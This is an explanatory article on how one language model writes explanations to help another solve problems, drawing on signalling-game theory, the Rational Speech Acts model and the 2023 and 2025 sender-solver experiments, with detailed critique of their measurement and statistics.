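# Cooperative Communication Between Language Models: Explanations Written by One Model for Another to Solve From

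## Background: one model writes, another must solve

Language models take in text and produce text, so one model's output can serve as another's input. Researchers use this to study one limited form of cooperation, in which a model that can solve a problem writes an explanation for a second model that cannot solve it alone. They score only the second model's answer, so the explanation is judged by how well it helps that model solve the problem.

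Suppose the problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 that are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. The first model could write "400", which gives the answer without explaining it. It could instead write that 500 of the numbers are divisible by 2 and 200 by 5, that adding these counts includes every multiple of 10 twice, and that the corrected total must be subtracted from 1,000. A second model that had simply added 500 and 200 could then see what it had missed, but it would still have to do the arithmetic. The first model could also write only "use inclusion-exclusion", the name of the general rule for correcting such double counts. That would be correct, but it would help only if the second model knew how to apply the rule.

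The sender is the model that writes, and the solver is the model that must answer. Many papers call them teacher and student. An explanation is text written to help the solver work out the answer for itself. If it stops one trivial step short of the result, it still gives the answer away (answer leakage). A reasoning trace is the step-by-step working that a model writes for its own use before it answers, though someone may later give it to another model. A model family is a line of models from one developer, such as GPT, Claude, Llama or Qwen. The sender and solver often come from different families, so they have been trained differently.

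### Help at the moment of solving

Engineers can also use a strong model's explanations to train a weaker one, a method called distillation. Training on a large number of explanations changes the weaker model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it responds to any input. The model then has to solve new problems without explanations. In the exchange described above, the weights do not change. The explanation appears in the solver's input alongside one problem and does not carry over to the next. This makes it much easier to see what a particular explanation did, since a distilled model improves through the combined effect of thousands of texts and a training run.

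Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, drew the same contrast. They argued that distillation does not account for the effort of communicating or address when or how a teacher should explain something to a given student. In their experiment, the solver on its own wrote its reasoning and then an answer. When the sender stepped in, its reasoning replaced the solver's, and the solver produced only the answer. The rest of the prompt was identical, so any difference in accuracy came from whose reasoning the solver answered from. They also tested an intermediate version, in which the sender's explanations of some problems went into the solver's prompt as worked examples and the solver then tackled other problems without help. This version also left the weights unchanged, but the explanations had to carry over to problems they were not about.

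### A common aim and a common code

The sender and solver succeed or fail together because only the solver's answer counts. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis called such situations coordination problems. In one of his examples, two people who want to meet must each choose where to go by guessing where the other will be, and "if either succeeds, so does the other". Language is another example, since people care little which language they adopt as long as those around them adopt it too.

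Lewis's signalling game is an even simpler model of communication. *Convention for One* (2026), a philosophical note on the conventions people keep with themselves, describes its simplest version. The world is in one of two states. The sender observes the state and sends signal a or signal b. The receiver observes only the signal and chooses one of two acts. Both get 1 if the act fits the state and 0 if it does not. Signal a can stand for state 1 and b for state 2, or the other way round, as long as both players use the same code.

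If the two states are equally likely, the average payoff to each player comes out as follows.

| | Receiver takes a as state 1, b as state 2 | Receiver takes a as state 2, b as state 1 | Receiver always chooses act 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender uses a for state 1, b for state 2 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Sender uses b for state 1, a for state 2 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Sender always sends a | ½ | ½ | ½ |

In the cells with zeros, each player follows a sensible rule and their interests are identical, yet the receiver is wrong every time and would do better to ignore the signal and guess.

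The bottom right corner is a different sort of failure. Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, explain it with Lewis's example of the lantern code from the American Revolution. The sexton of a Boston church hangs one lantern if the British are coming by land and two if by sea, and Paul Revere prepares accordingly. If the sexton hung the same lanterns whatever he saw, Revere could do no better than choose one all-purpose defence, and if Revere always used that defence, the sexton would gain nothing by varying the lanterns. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither can improve the outcome by changing his behaviour alone. Two players who want exactly the same outcome can therefore be stuck with no communication.

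Language models start from a better position than this, since ordinary English and mathematical notation already settle most of the code. Smaller mismatches remain, such as a skipped step or the name of a theorem that the solver cannot apply. People resolve these over time. In Lewis's account they rely on precedent, because a pair who have coordinated before expect to do it the same way again. Planer and Godfrey-Smith add natural selection, trial and error, and imitation of whatever succeeds. A sender and a solver that meet over a single problem have no such history unless somebody has trained it into them.

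The receiver in Lewis's signalling game lacks a fact, whereas the solver usually has the whole problem but lacks the ability to work it out. The ideal message in that game simply tells the receiver what to do, so the theory gives no reason to prefer an explanation to a bare answer. That preference has to come from an interest in whether the solver can do any of the work itself.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposes a research programme on how people and machines can find ways to improve their joint welfare. It names four capabilities that cooperation needs: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and building institutions. The first two are relevant to a sender and a solver that share a single score, since neither has anything to gain by breaking a promise to the other. One of the paper's everyday examples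 is whether a self-driving car could communicate well enough with another brand of car to travel in close convoy.

Dafoe and colleagues held that communication requires common ground, meaning background knowledge that each side presumes the other has, even in the easiest case, where the two sides have the same interests, similar background knowledge and no limit on how much data they can exchange. More complex messages need more common ground. Scuba divers use a few hand signals, each with one precise meaning, while American Sign Language has the ambiguity and range of a spoken language and takes far longer to learn. A page of mathematical explanation needs a lot of common ground. Dafoe and colleagues also held that a teacher must change its own behaviour so that the student learns better. They thought this hard for a machine to learn, because a teacher's performance can be judged only once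 the student has learned, perhaps long afterwards. That delay mostly disappears when the help concerns one problem and the solver answers at once, which is part of the appeal of the set-up.

### Choosing words for a listener

How should a sender decide what to write? The Rational Speech Acts model, a mathematical account of how people choose and interpret words, offers an answer. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, showed people three objects and asked, for instance, whether they would use "blue" or "circle" to pick out the middle one. In the model, a speaker prefers the word that leaves a listener with less doubt about which object she means. Frank and Goodman wrote the speaker's utility, in their *Supplementary Materials for Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012), as

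utility of a word = its informativeness − its cost

where cost can stand for length or any other effort of producing it.

*Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, a later review by the same two researchers (Goodman and Frank, 2016), gives an example small enough to compute by hand. The speaker's friend is one of three faces: one with a hat and glasses, one with glasses only, and one with neither. The speaker can say either "my friend has glasses" or "my friend has a hat". She imagines a literal listener, who considers only the literal meaning of each sentence. This listener would pick the first face if he heard "hat", but would consider the first two equally likely if he heard "glasses".

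In the model, the speaker picks a sentence in proportion to e^(αU), where U is the logarithm of the probability that the literal listener would give to the right face, and α measures how strictly she picks the best option. If α is 1 and utterance cost is ignored, the exponential and logarithm cancel, so she picks each sentence in proportion to that probability. If her friend wears both a hat and glasses, the probability is 1 for "hat" and ½ for "glasses", so she says "hat" two-thirds of the time. If her friend wears only glasses, she always says "glasses". A real listener who knows how a helpful speaker chooses can infer more than the sentence states. If he considers the faces equally likely at first and hears "glasses", he weighs 1 for the face with only glasses against ⅓ for the face with both, giving the first a probability of ¾.

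In Frank and Goodman's experiment, the model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with people's bets on what a speaker would say and at 0.99 with their bets on what a listener would understand. The words were about equally difficult, and Frank and Goodman treated cost as constant, so the experiment tested the informativeness half of the formula but not the trade-off with cost. Later studies that Goodman and Frank review varied the cost, in dollars or in how fast a speaker could type, and found that listeners took it into account.

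Applied to language models, the formula means that a sender should write as much as its particular solver needs and no more. A strong solver may need one line where a weak one needs every step, so a sender that misjudges its solver will write the wrong explanation even if the rest of its reasoning is flawless. The evidence on humans does not show that speakers generally get this right. Goodman and Frank distinguish the claim that listeners treat speakers as rational from the claim that speakers are rational, and on the second they acknowledge a large body of evidence that speakers are egocentric and error-prone. A sender that writes what it would have written for itself would be making the same egocentric error.

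Saha and colleagues borrowed the idea of limiting communication, but in a rougher form. They gave the sender a budget, which was the share of problems it could explain, and varied it from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points. Every explanation counted equally toward the budget regardless of length, so the sender had to choose when to explain but had no incentive to be brief.

### Measuring the gain

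The basic score compares the solver with itself. Researchers first run it on a set of problems with no message, which gives the unaided baseline, and then run it on the same problems with the sender's messages. The gain, in percentage points, is

gain = accuracy with the message − unaided baseline

How much a message appears to help depends heavily on what the solver may do in the baseline. For Saha and colleagues, an "unaided" solver wrote out its own reasoning before answering. Flan-T5-Large, a small Google model, scored 58% this way on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions where guessing would get about half. Other experiments use an answer-only format, in which the solver must answer without writing out any reasoning. A solver might score 60% with written reasoning and 45% without it. If a message raises its score to 72%, the gain is 12 points over the first baseline and 27 over the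 second. Much of the larger gain may come from the solver having any written reasoning to read, whoever wrote it.

The gain is also a net figure. Imagine 100 problems, of which the solver gets 60 right unaided and 72 right with the message. It would be natural to say that the message helped on 12 problems. But it may have repaired 17 answers that were wrong and spoiled 5 that were right:

60 + 17 − 5 = 72

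Another sender might repair 12 wrong answers and spoil none, and a third might repair all 40 wrong answers but spoil 28 right ones. All three have a gain of 12. Anyone deciding whether to show a solver the message would want to know which kind of sender wrote it, and some later experiments report repaired and spoiled answers separately.

The numbers of repaired and spoiled answers also affect how far to trust the net gain. Language models often give different answers when run twice on the same input, so some answers would have changed without any message. In the first case, 22 answers changed. If each change had been equally likely to repair or spoil an answer, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 5 would occur about 1.7% of the time. For the sender that repaired 40 answers and spoiled 28, a split at least that uneven would occur nearly 20% of the time, so the evidence for its gain is much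 weaker, even though the gain is the same.

### Did the solver use the message?

A positive gain doesn't show that the message's content caused it. Any page of careful prose might improve a solver's answers a little, perhaps by showing it the expected format. A simple check comes from work on emergent communication, in which neural networks start without a language and invent their own codes during training.

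Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2020), in *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages*, trained pairs of networks on a guessing game. The sender saw a number written as eight binary digits. The receiver saw some or all of those digits, got a single symbol from the sender, and had to produce the whole number. When some digits were hidden from the receiver, the symbols carried little more than the information it was missing. When the receiver could already see all eight digits, however, the symbols still varied with the number and carried considerable information, so someone who looked only at the messages would have concluded that the networks were communicating.

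Kharitonov and colleagues then shuffled the messages, so that the receiver got its own digits with a symbol meant for some other number. Shuffling preserves how often each message appears and breaks only the link between message and problem. When the receiver could see all eight digits, it did practically as well as before, because it had been ignoring the messages.

The equivalent test for explanations is to give the solver one written for a different problem and see whether accuracy falls. The solver described earlier got 60 problems right unaided and 72 with its proper messages. If it still gets 71 with shuffled messages, almost none of the gain came from their content. If it drops back to 60, the content mattered. It might also fall to 45, because a fluent explanation of the wrong problem can mislead the solver, which makes results harder to interpret for language models than for networks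 exchanging single symbols. The drop from 72 to 45 would then combine the loss of a useful message with the harm done by a misleading one, so the shuffled score should be compared with the unaided baseline and not replace it.

Bare answers would easily pass this test, since a solver that copies whatever it receives does very badly once the answers are shuffled. The networks seem to have learned to send bare answers in a second game from Kharitonov and colleagues. The sender saw a picture of two handwritten digits, and the receiver had to name the picture's class without seeing it. The messages carried little more information than a class label needs, which the researchers interpreted as the sender doing the classifying itself and passing on the result.

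## The central experiment: explaining maths to a named or unnamed solver

*Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether knowing the reader's name is enough for a language model to suit an explanation to that reader. One model, the sender, explained maths problems to another, the solver. The sender's instructions either named the solver or called it "another agent". The identity effect is the solver's accuracy when the sender knew its name minus its accuracy when the sender did not. This effect reached 10 percentage points for weak solvers.

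The experiment was one of three case studies in a paper on what the researchers call interlocutor awareness, a model's ability to identify the model it is dealing with and adapt to it. They also tested whether models recognise one another's writing and whether they try to please a judge they can identify.

### How the experiment worked

Choi and colleagues drew 100 problems at random from Level 4 of MATH, a collection of competition problems graded from Level 1 to Level 5. They wanted problems hard enough to separate strong models from weak ones but still solvable by models of the time, and they used only 100 to control the cost.

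Four models acted as senders and six as solvers, which makes 24 pairs. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku were both, so each sometimes explained a problem to itself. All eight models came out between May 2024 and April 2025. Much stronger models have since replaced them, and the results may not apply to these newer models.

| Model | Role | Released | Training data ends | Parameters | Temperature |
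|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | both | Jul 2024 | Oct 2023 | undisclosed | 1.0 |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | sender | Apr 2025 | Jun 2024 | undisclosed | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (Anthropic) | both | Oct 2024 | Jul 2024 | undisclosed | 0.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | sender | Feb 2025 | Oct 2024 | undisclosed | 0.3 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 (Mistral) | solver | May 2024 | unknown | 7 billion | 0.5 |
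| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | solver | Dec 2024 | Dec 2023 | 70 billion | 0.7 |
| Qwen3 235B (Alibaba) | solver | Apr 2025 | unknown | 235 billion | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | solver | Jan 2025 | Jul 2024 | 671 billion | 1.0 |

A model's parameters are its weights, and their number is a rough guide to how capable the model is. Temperature sets how random a model's choice of words is, and the researchers left it at each model's default. Each pair went through the 100 problems three times in each condition, producing a total of 14,400 answers.

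The sender's standing instructions described it as a maths assistant responsible for helping the solver and required a message in two parts. The sender first had to restate the whole problem in its own words, then explain how to solve it, "tailored to the agent's capabilities and characteristics". The instructions said that the solver would see only this message, and they told the sender not to reveal the final answer anywhere in it. A second prompt gave the sender the problem and again asked it to consider the solver's capabilities and characteristics.

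In the named condition, both prompts included the solver's name. In the unnamed condition, "another agent" replaced the name and nothing else changed. The sender was therefore instructed to tailor its explanation to the solver in both conditions, even though the unnamed prompt gave it no information about which solver that was.

A name can also give the sender a lot of information about the solver. "Mistral 7B Instruct", which appears in one of the published prompts, identifies a language model, its developer and its size, whereas "another agent" might not even be a language model. Because 7 billion parameters is small, a sender that had never come across this model could still guess from the name that it was weak.

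The solver received the sender's message with an instruction to solve the problem and return only the final answer in a box, without steps. It therefore had to do all the remaining arithmetic at once. DeepSeek R1 had an advantage over Mistral because it writes a reasoning trace before it replies.

The sender's instructions did not mention the format, which required the solver to answer immediately. A sender could therefore reasonably write "solve this equation, then add the two results" without knowing that the solver had no room to work through those steps. The two models lacked some of the common ground that a helpful explanation depends on. The sender could compensate only by doing more of the calculation itself, and telling it that the solver was small gave it a reason to do so.

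The solver also had no way to check the restatement. If the sender dropped a condition or changed a number, the solver would work on the wrong problem. The solver's accuracy therefore depended on both how faithfully the sender restated the problem and how well it explained the solution.

The sender could write up to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the solver up to 1,024. The paper gives the same limit for every solver and does not specify whether a reasoning trace counted towards it.

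Choi and colleagues marked the answers twice. A Python script extracted each boxed answer and compared it with the one in MATH, and a researcher then checked the answers by hand because the script had trouble recognising different ways of writing the same expression. They do not mention whether the researcher could see which condition an answer came from. Knowing the condition would make no difference to the marking of most answers, but it could for a borderline one, such as an unreduced fraction.

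### Which solvers did better

Choi and colleagues reported that naming the solver gave "a consistent accuracy improvement" overall. Accuracy rose most for the weaker solvers, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.3 70B, by up to 10 points, and hardly changed for Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1. The improvement was also more noticeable when the sender wrote for itself, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did, or for a model from the same developer, as o4-mini did for GPT-4o-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the only sender whose solvers did about equally well whether or not they were named.

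The researchers published the accuracies only as a bar chart, so "up to 10" is the most precise number in the text. The exceptions also make up half of the 24 pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the sender in 6 of them, and the other 6 pair the remaining three senders with Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1. The effect could be substantial in the 12 pairs that are not exceptions.

They explained the result for weak solvers by suggesting that senders know these models are limited and write more structured explanations for them, for example with bullet points. They thought strong solvers can interpret and reason well enough to manage with either version. That is plausible, but a solver that already answers nearly every problem correctly also has little room to improve. Testing whether a strong solver can benefit from a message written for it would require harder problems.

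They offered two explanations for the larger effect within a family. A model may have some implicit knowledge of itself that it uses when it explains, or it may find explanations from itself or a sibling easier to understand. The second explanation cannot account for the result on its own. If GPT-4o-mini finds o4-mini's writing easy to follow, it should do so whether or not o4-mini was given the solver's name, so its accuracy would rise in both conditions and the difference between them would stay the same.

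The dates in the table cast doubt on the idea that senders draw on knowledge of the solver. The training data for o4-mini ended in June 2024, a month before GPT-4o-mini came out, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's ended in July 2024, three months before its own release. Neither can have read test scores or reviews of the solver it supposedly knew well, unless its developer added them at a later stage of training. GPT-4o-mini's data ended before any of the six solvers was released, although an earlier Mistral 7B existed by then. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the most recent data, and so the best chance of having read about the weaker solvers, but it showed no identity effect. Senders may still have useful knowledge of the solvers, but the evidence fits at least as well with their guessing from words like "mini" and "7B".

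Choi and colleagues attributed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result to its strong ability to explain. If they are right, the messages it wrote for an unnamed solver should already suit a weak one, and Mistral should do at least as well with them as with the messages other senders wrote for a named solver. Claude may also have ignored the name. It also ran at the lowest temperature of the four senders, so its messages probably varied less between runs.

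### Two problems with both messages in full

The paper prints two problems with the messages o4-mini wrote in both conditions. In each case, the solver got the problem right with the message written for a named solver and wrong with the one written for an unnamed solver.

The first problem, for GPT-4o-mini, gives two equations, 2^(x+1) = 4^(x−7) and 8^(3y) = 16^(−y+13), and asks for x + y. Since 4, 8 and 16 are all powers of 2, both sides of each equation can become powers of 2, and the exponents must then be equal:

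x + 1 = 2(x − 7), so x = 15

9y = 4(−y + 13), so 13y = 52 and y = 4

The sum is 19. The second problem, for Mistral, asks for the probability that three dice add up to 16. Only two combinations work, 6-6-4 and 6-5-5, and each can fall in three orders. That makes 6 favourable outcomes out of 6 × 6 × 6 = 216, so the probability is 6/216, or 1/36.

| | Solver's name given | Solver called "another agent" |
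|---|---|---|
| Exponents: equation for x | x + 1 = 2x − 14 | x + 1 = 2(x − 7) |
| Exponents: equation for y | 9y = −4y + 52 | 9y = 4(−y + 13) |
| Marked as solved | yes | no |
| Dice: favourable outcomes | 3 + 3 = 6 | N₁ + N₂, left for the solver to count |
| Dice: probability | 6/216 | (favourable outcomes)/216 |
| Marked as solved | yes | no |

In the exponent problem, both messages explain the same method in the same order. In the named one, o4-mini has also multiplied out the brackets. GPT-4o-mini still had to solve two equations and add the results, so o4-mini had not given away the answer. But it had removed two multiplications from a calculation that GPT-4o-mini had to do without writing anything down, and that may have been enough. The result may also have been luck, because GPT-4o-mini ran at a temperature of 1.0 and another attempt with the same two messages could have come out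 differently.

The dice problem is a clear case of answer leakage. The named message ends with 6/216, which is the correct answer in unreduced form. Mistral only had to copy the fraction into the box, or reduce it to 1/36 if the marker required that. The table in the paper shows whether Mistral's answer was right, but not what it wrote. With the unnamed message, Mistral still had to count the orders for both combinations, add them and form the fraction.

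Choi and colleagues wrote that the explanations for Mistral were more detailed, "implicitly revealing the answer to the question", and took this as a possible hint that o4-mini knows Mistral is weak. Their interpretation of the sender's behaviour is reasonable, since a sender optimising only for the score should do most of the calculation for a solver that can barely calculate.

It is much weaker evidence that the explanation taught Mistral anything. Suppose naming a weak solver led the sender to give away the answer on 10 more problems out of 100, all of which the solver would otherwise have got wrong. Accuracy would rise by up to 10 points even if the explanations were no better in any other way. The paper does not report how often the sender gave away the answer.

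The printed messages also don't fit well with the idea that structure made the difference. Choi and colleagues described the explanations for an unnamed solver as generally rather brief, with more prose and fewer bullet points and equations. But both printed messages for an unnamed solver have labelled steps and equations, and the one about dice is clearly longer than its named counterpart. The messages in each pair differ mainly in how much of the calculation o4-mini had done.

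The dice messages differ in another way that could have hurt the unnamed version, which ends with a note that begins "Do not simplify or state the numerical result here". This looks like o4-mini's own instruction not to reveal the answer, copied into the message, and Mistral may have taken it as an order not to give a number. The named message for the exponent problem contains a similar line, and GPT-4o-mini still answered correctly, but a weaker model might have been more easily confused.

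### Comparisons that the experiment lacks

Choi and colleagues set out to measure the difference that naming the solver makes. Their two conditions are enough for that, but explaining the difference would require several more conditions.

| Missing comparison | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Solver gets the original problem and no message | Whether the messages help at all |
| Solver gets only the restatement | How much the explanation adds to the restated problem |
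| Sender gets a false name | Whether the name has to be the right one |
| Sender gets a description of the solver's ability but no name | Whether knowing that the solver is weak is enough |
| Named and unnamed messages have equal length | Whether extra text accounts for the effect |
| Researchers count the messages that give the answer away | How much of the effect comes from leakage |

Without the solver's score on the original problems alone, there is no baseline for measuring how much the messages help. Suppose a solver scores 50% with unnamed messages and 60% with named ones, so naming the solver adds 10 points. If it scores 40% on the original problems, both kinds of message help, and the named ones help twice as much. If it scores 65%, both kinds lower its score, and naming the solver only makes the loss smaller. The baseline would also have to use the answer-only format.

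Giving the sender a false name for the solver would test tailoring most directly. The sender could write one set of messages for "Mistral 7B" and another for "DeepSeek R1", and both solvers could read both sets. If senders tailor their explanations, each solver should do best with the messages written for it. If Mistral scores 50% with its own messages and 40% with DeepSeek's, while DeepSeek scores 95% with either, then naming Mistral only led the sender to write a more helpful message that it could have sent to everyone.

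Yang, Deen and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Interpretation Risk*, made this point precise. They compared the best that a sender can do when it picks a message for each reader with the best it can do when it has to send every reader the same one. They stated the result in terms of losses, but it works the same way for accuracy:

value of knowing the reader = average accuracy with the best message for each reader − average accuracy with the best single message

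In the example above, suppose each solver is equally likely to be the reader. Sending everyone the Mistral version gives an average of (50 + 95)/2 = 72.5%. Choosing separately for each solver also gives 72.5%, so knowing the reader adds nothing. If the extra detail distracted DeepSeek and lowered its score to 91%, sending everyone the Mistral version would average 70.5%. Choosing separately would still average 72.5%, so knowing the reader would add 2 points. However much readers differ in ability, knowing which one is reading helps only if different readers do best with different messages.

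Yang and colleagues also ran an experiment that included some of the comparisons missing from the maths study. It used factual questions and measured whether a model understood what each question was asking for. For "Who designed this building?", for instance, the model had to recognise that the question called for a person's name and not a profession. A language model rewrote 1,579 questions for five different readers. The error rate was 4.16% with the original wording and 3.85% with a general rewrite. A rewrite guided by data on past misreadings and a guess at the reader's identity from its earlier answers reduced the rate to 2.31%. The rate was 2.30% when the researchers supplied the true identity instead of the guess.

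Nearly all of the improvement came from a repair that suited every reader. In 97% of the messages that changed, the rewriter kept the question and added a line stating what kind of answer was wanted. Errors fell by 4.96 points for the reader that had misread most often, but by less than 0.7 points for three of the others. Similarly, the effects in the maths experiment were large for weak solvers and small for strong ones. Choi and colleagues took this as a sign that senders knew the weak solvers' limits, but the same pattern can also appear when every reader gets the same improvement and the weakest have the most to gain.

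In this experiment, information about the reader cut the calibration error in predictions of misreading by 68%, so the predicted error rates came much closer to the real ones. This advantage disappeared when Yang and colleagues shuffled the readers' identities during training. The sender could therefore learn which readers were likely to misunderstand, but this rarely changed what it should write. Maths explanations may well be different, since solvers with different weaknesses could need different explanations. A false-name test would show whether they do.

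Choi and colleagues acknowledged that the wording of the prompts is a further limitation. They mostly used a single prompt structure for each condition and recommended that later studies try several equivalent versions. The unnamed condition used the phrase "another agent", which is a vague way to describe a reader whose capabilities the sender is supposed to consider. If using "a language model" or "a student" instead had led to better explanations, part of the identity effect would be due to this wording.

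### How much of a 10-point difference could be chance?

The error bars in the chart are 95% confidence intervals over the three runs. They indicate roughly how much the accuracies would vary if the same models attempted the same 100 problems again, but not how much the result depends on which 100 problems the researchers drew.

As an invented example, suppose a solver attempts 100 problems once in each condition. It solves 18 only with the named message and 8 only with the unnamed message. On the other 74, it is either right in both conditions or wrong in both. The identity effect is 18 − 8 = 10 percentage points.

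Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for a comparison of this kind, in which both scores come from the same questions. Each problem gets a difference d, which is 1 if only the named message worked, −1 if only the unnamed one did, and 0 otherwise. With n problems and an average difference of d̄,

standard error = √( Σ(d − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )

Here the sum is 26 − 100 × 0.1² = 25, because 26 problems have a difference of 1 or −1. The standard error is √(25/9,900), or about 0.05, which is 5 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the measured 10 points, from just above 0 to nearly 20. The true effect could easily be 3 or 17 points.

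Even that interval is probably a little too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests for which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the standard formula's 95% intervals for a single model contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. An error of this size matters in the invented example because the interval only narrowly excludes zero. A split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would in fact occur by chance 7.6% of the time, above the conventional 5% threshold.

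Running the experiment three times helps, but only with part of the uncertainty. Some of it comes from the models, which may write a different message or give a different answer each time. The rest comes from the problems, because naming the solver may help with some kinds of problem and not with others. A sample that happened to contain a lot of counting problems might favour the named messages, for example, and it would do so on every run. For K runs on each of n problems, the variance of the average difference, which is the square of its standard error, is

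(variance between problems + variance between runs / K) / n

More runs shrink only the second term. In the invented example, the two variances add up to about 0.25 per problem. The benefit of extra runs depends on how that total is split between the two.

| Variance between problems | Variance between runs | Standard error, 1 run | 3 runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 5.0 points | 3.4 | 2.2 |
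| 0.125 | 0.125 | 5.0 points | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 5.0 points | 4.7 | 4.5 |

The top row is probably the most realistic. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models on 500 MATH problems and found that the standard error from the choice of problems was typically less than half of that from varying answers. A ratio of one half corresponds to variances of 0.05 and 0.20. The ratio may differ here, because one solver reads two messages instead of two models being compared. If it is similar, three runs were well worth doing, but an interval that reflects only the runs would be too narrow.

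Three runs also give only a rough estimate of the variation between runs. If a solver scores 60%, 62% and 64%, a 95% interval that multiplies the standard error by 1.96 extends 2.3 points either side of the average. With 4.30, the multiplier statisticians recommend for three measurements, it extends 5 points. Wang showed that the spread of a few run averages is a poor estimate of this variation, and that measuring how often the answers to each problem change gives a far more accurate one.

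Choosing the largest of 24 results also makes a chance finding more likely. Even if naming the solver made no difference on average in any pair, some pairs would show a positive effect by chance. With a standard error of 5 points, the chance that at least one of the 24 pairs would show an effect of 10 points or more is 42%. With a standard error of 3.4 points, it is about 4%. These figures treat the pairs as independent, although they all share the same 100 problems. Still, the chance depends heavily on the standard error, which Choi and colleagues did not report. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, recommends accounting for both the shared questions and the number of comparisons before ranking models, and the same advice applies to ranking pairs.

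The researchers reported an improvement that was consistent overall, which supports their claim because chance would rarely push many independent comparisons in the same direction. This argument is somewhat weaker because the pairs shared problems, and a sample that happened to suit named messages could raise the effect in several pairs at once. It seems likely that naming a weak solver did improve its accuracy in this set-up, though perhaps by much less than 10 points on average.

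More problems would reduce both kinds of uncertainty. Miller gives a formula for the number needed to detect an effect of a given size. With the variances in the top row of the table and three runs, about 90 problems would be enough to detect a true effect of 10 points 80% of the time, and an effect of 5 points would take about 370. Running 370 problems would be practical for a few of the most interesting pairs, and the MATH test set contains 5,000 across all its levels.

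## Tailoring an explanation by predicting the solver's mistakes

A solver's name gives the sender only a hint about what the solver can do. Saha and colleagues had already tried a more direct approach in 2023. They showed the sender a few of the solver's past answers and had it predict which new problems the solver would get wrong and whether an explanation would help. The prompt called the solver "an AI model" and didn't give its name.

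The solvers and senders came from two families, Google's Flan-T5 and Meta's LLaMA, and ranged from 780 million to 65 billion parameters. All are very weak by current standards. They worked on yes-no questions from StrategyQA, five-option questions from CommonsenseQA, and maths word problems from GSM8K.

The explanations contained much of what the solver needed. One StrategyQA question asks whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries. The human-written explanation states that bending can make back pain worse and that strawberries grow close to the ground, so the solver only has to conclude "no". Saha and colleagues checked up to 100 explanations by hand to confirm that they did not state the answer outright. But the human explanations for CommonsenseQA give reasons for the right option and against the other four, which leaves the solver very little to do. A full GSM8K explanation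 would end with the answer, so the sender passed on only its first step. If Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, the first step gives 24 clips for May, and the solver still has to add the two months.

### Explaining every problem

Before any tailoring, Saha and colleagues measured what ordinary explanations did.

| Solver | Sender | Questions | Unaided baseline | Every problem explained |
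|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Large | Flan-T5-XL (larger) | StrategyQA | 58.5% | 63.0% |
| LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-65B | StrategyQA | 61.1% | 69.4% |
| Flan-T5-Large | LLaMA-65B | StrategyQA | 58.5% | 67.0% |
| Flan-T5-Large | Flan-T5-XL | CommonsenseQA | 84.8% | 89.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B | GSM8K | 9.6% | 12.3% |
| Flan-T5-XL | Flan-T5-Large | StrategyQA | 68.1% | 61.9% |
| LLaMA-65B | LLaMA-7B | StrategyQA | 77.6% | 69.1% |
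| LLaMA-65B | a Flan-T5 model | StrategyQA | 77.6% | 62.2% |

Solvers did better with explanations from a stronger sender and worse with explanations from a weaker one. The harm came partly from the design, which replaced the solver's own reasoning with the sender's. On StrategyQA, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-65B each scored about 69% with the other's explanations, halfway between their unaided scores. The two Flan-T5 models also scored close to the midpoint between their unaided scores.

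Explanations also helped when the two models came from different families. Flan-T5-Large gained 8.4 points from LLaMA-65B's explanations but only 4.5 from those of a larger Flan-T5 model, probably because LLaMA-65B is much stronger. These results give no sign that the two models need to be related.

Human explanations helped the solvers far more than any model's did. They raised Flan-T5-Large's accuracy to 82% on StrategyQA and LLaMA-7B's to 21% on GSM8K, even though nobody wrote them for a particular solver. These solvers could therefore have benefited from much better explanations than the sender models wrote.

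### Choosing which problems to explain

Saha and colleagues then limited the share of problems that the sender could explain. To spend this budget well, the sender ranked the problems by

expected utility = predicted confidence with the explanation − predicted confidence without it

Confidence here means the probability the solver assigns to the right answer. The sender predicted it by imitating the solver. To predict confidence without help, the sender was given a few examples of the solver's reasoning and answers, then answered the new problem in the same manner. To predict confidence with help, it was given examples of its own explanations followed by the solver's answers, then added its new explanation and predicted the solver's answer.

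Suppose there are three yes-no questions, and the solver answers correctly whenever its confidence in the right answer is above 0.5.

| Problem | Predicted confidence without explanation | With explanation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.80 | +0.40 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.30 | +0.15 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |

If the sender can explain only one problem, it should choose A, where the explanation turns a wrong answer into a right one. Choosing the problem on which the solver is weakest would waste the explanation on B, which the solver would still get wrong. Choosing the one with the highest confidence after the explanation would waste it on C, which the solver gets right anyway. Saha and colleagues tried both shortcuts, which reached 64.2% and 64.8% at a 20% budget, compared with 67.8% for expected utility.

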